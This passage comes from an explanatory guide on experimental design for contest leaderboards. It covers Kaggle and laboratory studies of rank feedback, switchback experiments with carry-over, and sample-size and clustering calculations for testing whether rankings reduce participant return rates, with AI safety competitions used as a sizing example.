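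All the contests paid by rank, so the experiment tested whether people should see their ranks during a contest, not whether rank should decide the prize. Because each student had only four rivals, Lemus and Marshall also fitted a model to 57 large Kaggle contests, which averaged 894 teams, and simulated hiding the leaderboard. In the simulation, submissions fell by about 21 per cent, mostly because the stronger players made fewer, but the best score rose in about a fifth of the contests.

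*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) predicts that a public leaderboard can reduce the number of attempts and the quality of the winning attempt when a contest has a fixed end. The paper's laboratory experiment largely supported that prediction. Organisers therefore shouldn't assume that the Kaggle result will hold for their own events.

The same design can compare prize rules. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) assigned groups of up to five students to one of three rules. The first gave the whole prize to the final leader. The second gave 30 per cent to whoever led two days before the end, and the third gave 30 per cent to the first person to pass a set score. Both gave the rest to the final leader. The set-score rule produced better results than the single final prize.

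### Turning a ranking on and off

A platform with one leaderboard for everybody can't split its contributors into separate groups, but it can toss a coin in each period to decide whether everyone sees the board. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes how ride-hailing companies use this method to test fares. Changing the fare for some of a city's drivers would affect the others, so the company switches the whole city at once.

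The main problem is carry-over, where one period's treatment affects later periods. A temporary rise in fares stops affecting a city after an hour or two, but a ranking's effects can last much longer. On a rolling 90-day board, points earned this month still count for the next two. Someone who gives up during a ranked month may never return, which lowers participation in unranked months too. Comparing ranked and unranked months would then understate the harm.

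Suppose an organiser runs daily challenges for 120 days, and showing the leaderboard on one day affects effort for the next two. The analysis can use only days with the same setting as the two days before, because only those show what a lasting change would do. In the best design that Bojinov and colleagues found, the organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to show the leaderboard on days 1 and 5, and then every second day until day 117, keeping the setting the same between tosses. Tossing a coin every day instead increases the worst-case expected squared error by about a quarter, because it produces fewer runs of three days with the same setting.

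The method also assumes that people don't react to future settings. A ride-hailing passenger doesn't know the next hour's price, but a bug hunter who knows that the board returns on Monday might save a finding until then. The organiser should therefore keep the schedule secret.

When the organiser doesn't know how long carry-over lasts, Bojinov and colleagues suggest running an experiment more than 100 times as long as the possible carry-over. A two-day effect would require about 200 days, and a month-long one over eight years. Switching therefore suits a live display during frequent short challenges better than it suits a board that affects people's reputations.

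An organiser with several separate programmes can turn the leaderboard on and off at different times in each, so that a new search tool released in June, for example, affects programmes with and without a leaderboard. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) combines balanced schedules of this kind with methods that allow for carry-over from one period to the next, which makes the estimates more precise.

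### How many people a test needs

Suppose 30 per cent of contributors normally return for the next event, and the organiser wants to know whether a ranking reduces this to 24 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula, which yields

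(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76] / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

The organiser needs about 855 people with a ranking and 855 without, if their decisions to return are independent. People in the same room influence one another, however, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 people chosen separately. The organiser corrects for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (people per room − 1) × correlation within rooms

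With 20 people per room and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each side of the comparison then needs about 1,670 people, or 84 rooms.

| People per room | Multiplier | People per side | Rooms per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,030 | 206 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,240 | 124 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1,670 | 84 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 2,520 | 64 |

Adding rooms helps more than enlarging them. But room size also changes the contest, so the organiser should test the size it intends to use.

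Few AI safety events are large enough for this test, which needs 168 rooms of 20 people. Gray Swan's 2025 competition had almost 2,000 participants, enough for about 100 rooms. Detecting the same fall just among the middle third of contributors would take about twice as many rooms again. Detecting a fall of only three points, from 30 to 27 per cent, would take about four times as many people.

The organiser should also choose one main measure before the test begins. Testing seven measures at three skill levels requires 21 comparisons. If the ranking has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is still a 66 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level.

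### What a small programme can do

With 60 people on each side, the estimated change in the return rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even before allowing for the grouping of people into rooms. A programme of this size can't detect a six-point fall, so it shouldn't treat a non-significant result as evidence that the ranking is harmless. Detecting even a large fall, from 30 to 15 per cent, would take about 12 rooms of 20 people on each side. Hemming and Taljaard recommend a statistical correction for trials with fewer than about 40 groups, and applying it here would require a few more rooms.

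A programme that runs regular events can randomly choose which ones have a ranking. Hemming and Taljaard put the minimum at eight events, four with a ranking and four without. There are 70 ways to choose four events out of eight, so the probability that chance alone puts all four ranked events above the others, or all four below, is 2 in 70, or about 3 per cent. With six events, it is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, so even a perfect separation wouldn't be significant at the 5 per cent level. Eight events can reveal only a very consistent effect, so the organiser should keep the targets as similar as possible.

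Measuring the same people with and without a ranking requires even fewer participants. To detect a change in score of half a standard deviation, the organiser would need 63 people in each of two separate groups, but only about 20 people in total if each is measured under both conditions and their two scores have a correlation of 0.7. Neither figure accounts for participants being grouped into rooms. The organiser should randomise which condition comes first, and avoid this design if the ranking is likely to affect people after it ends. If each person stays in one condition, using scores from before the test can still make the comparison between groups more precise.

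A small trial can also provide the return rate and the correlation within rooms that a platform needs to plan a larger test across many programmes. Its estimate of the ranking's effect is too unreliable to use in that planning, as Naqvi and colleagues warn.

Interviews can help explain a change that the numbers are too small to confirm. In studies of fairly similar people, most themes typically appear within 12 interviews, according to Naqvi and colleagues. The organiser should speak to people who have left as well as those who stayed. Before mentioning the leaderboard, the organiser should ask those who left what they did instead.
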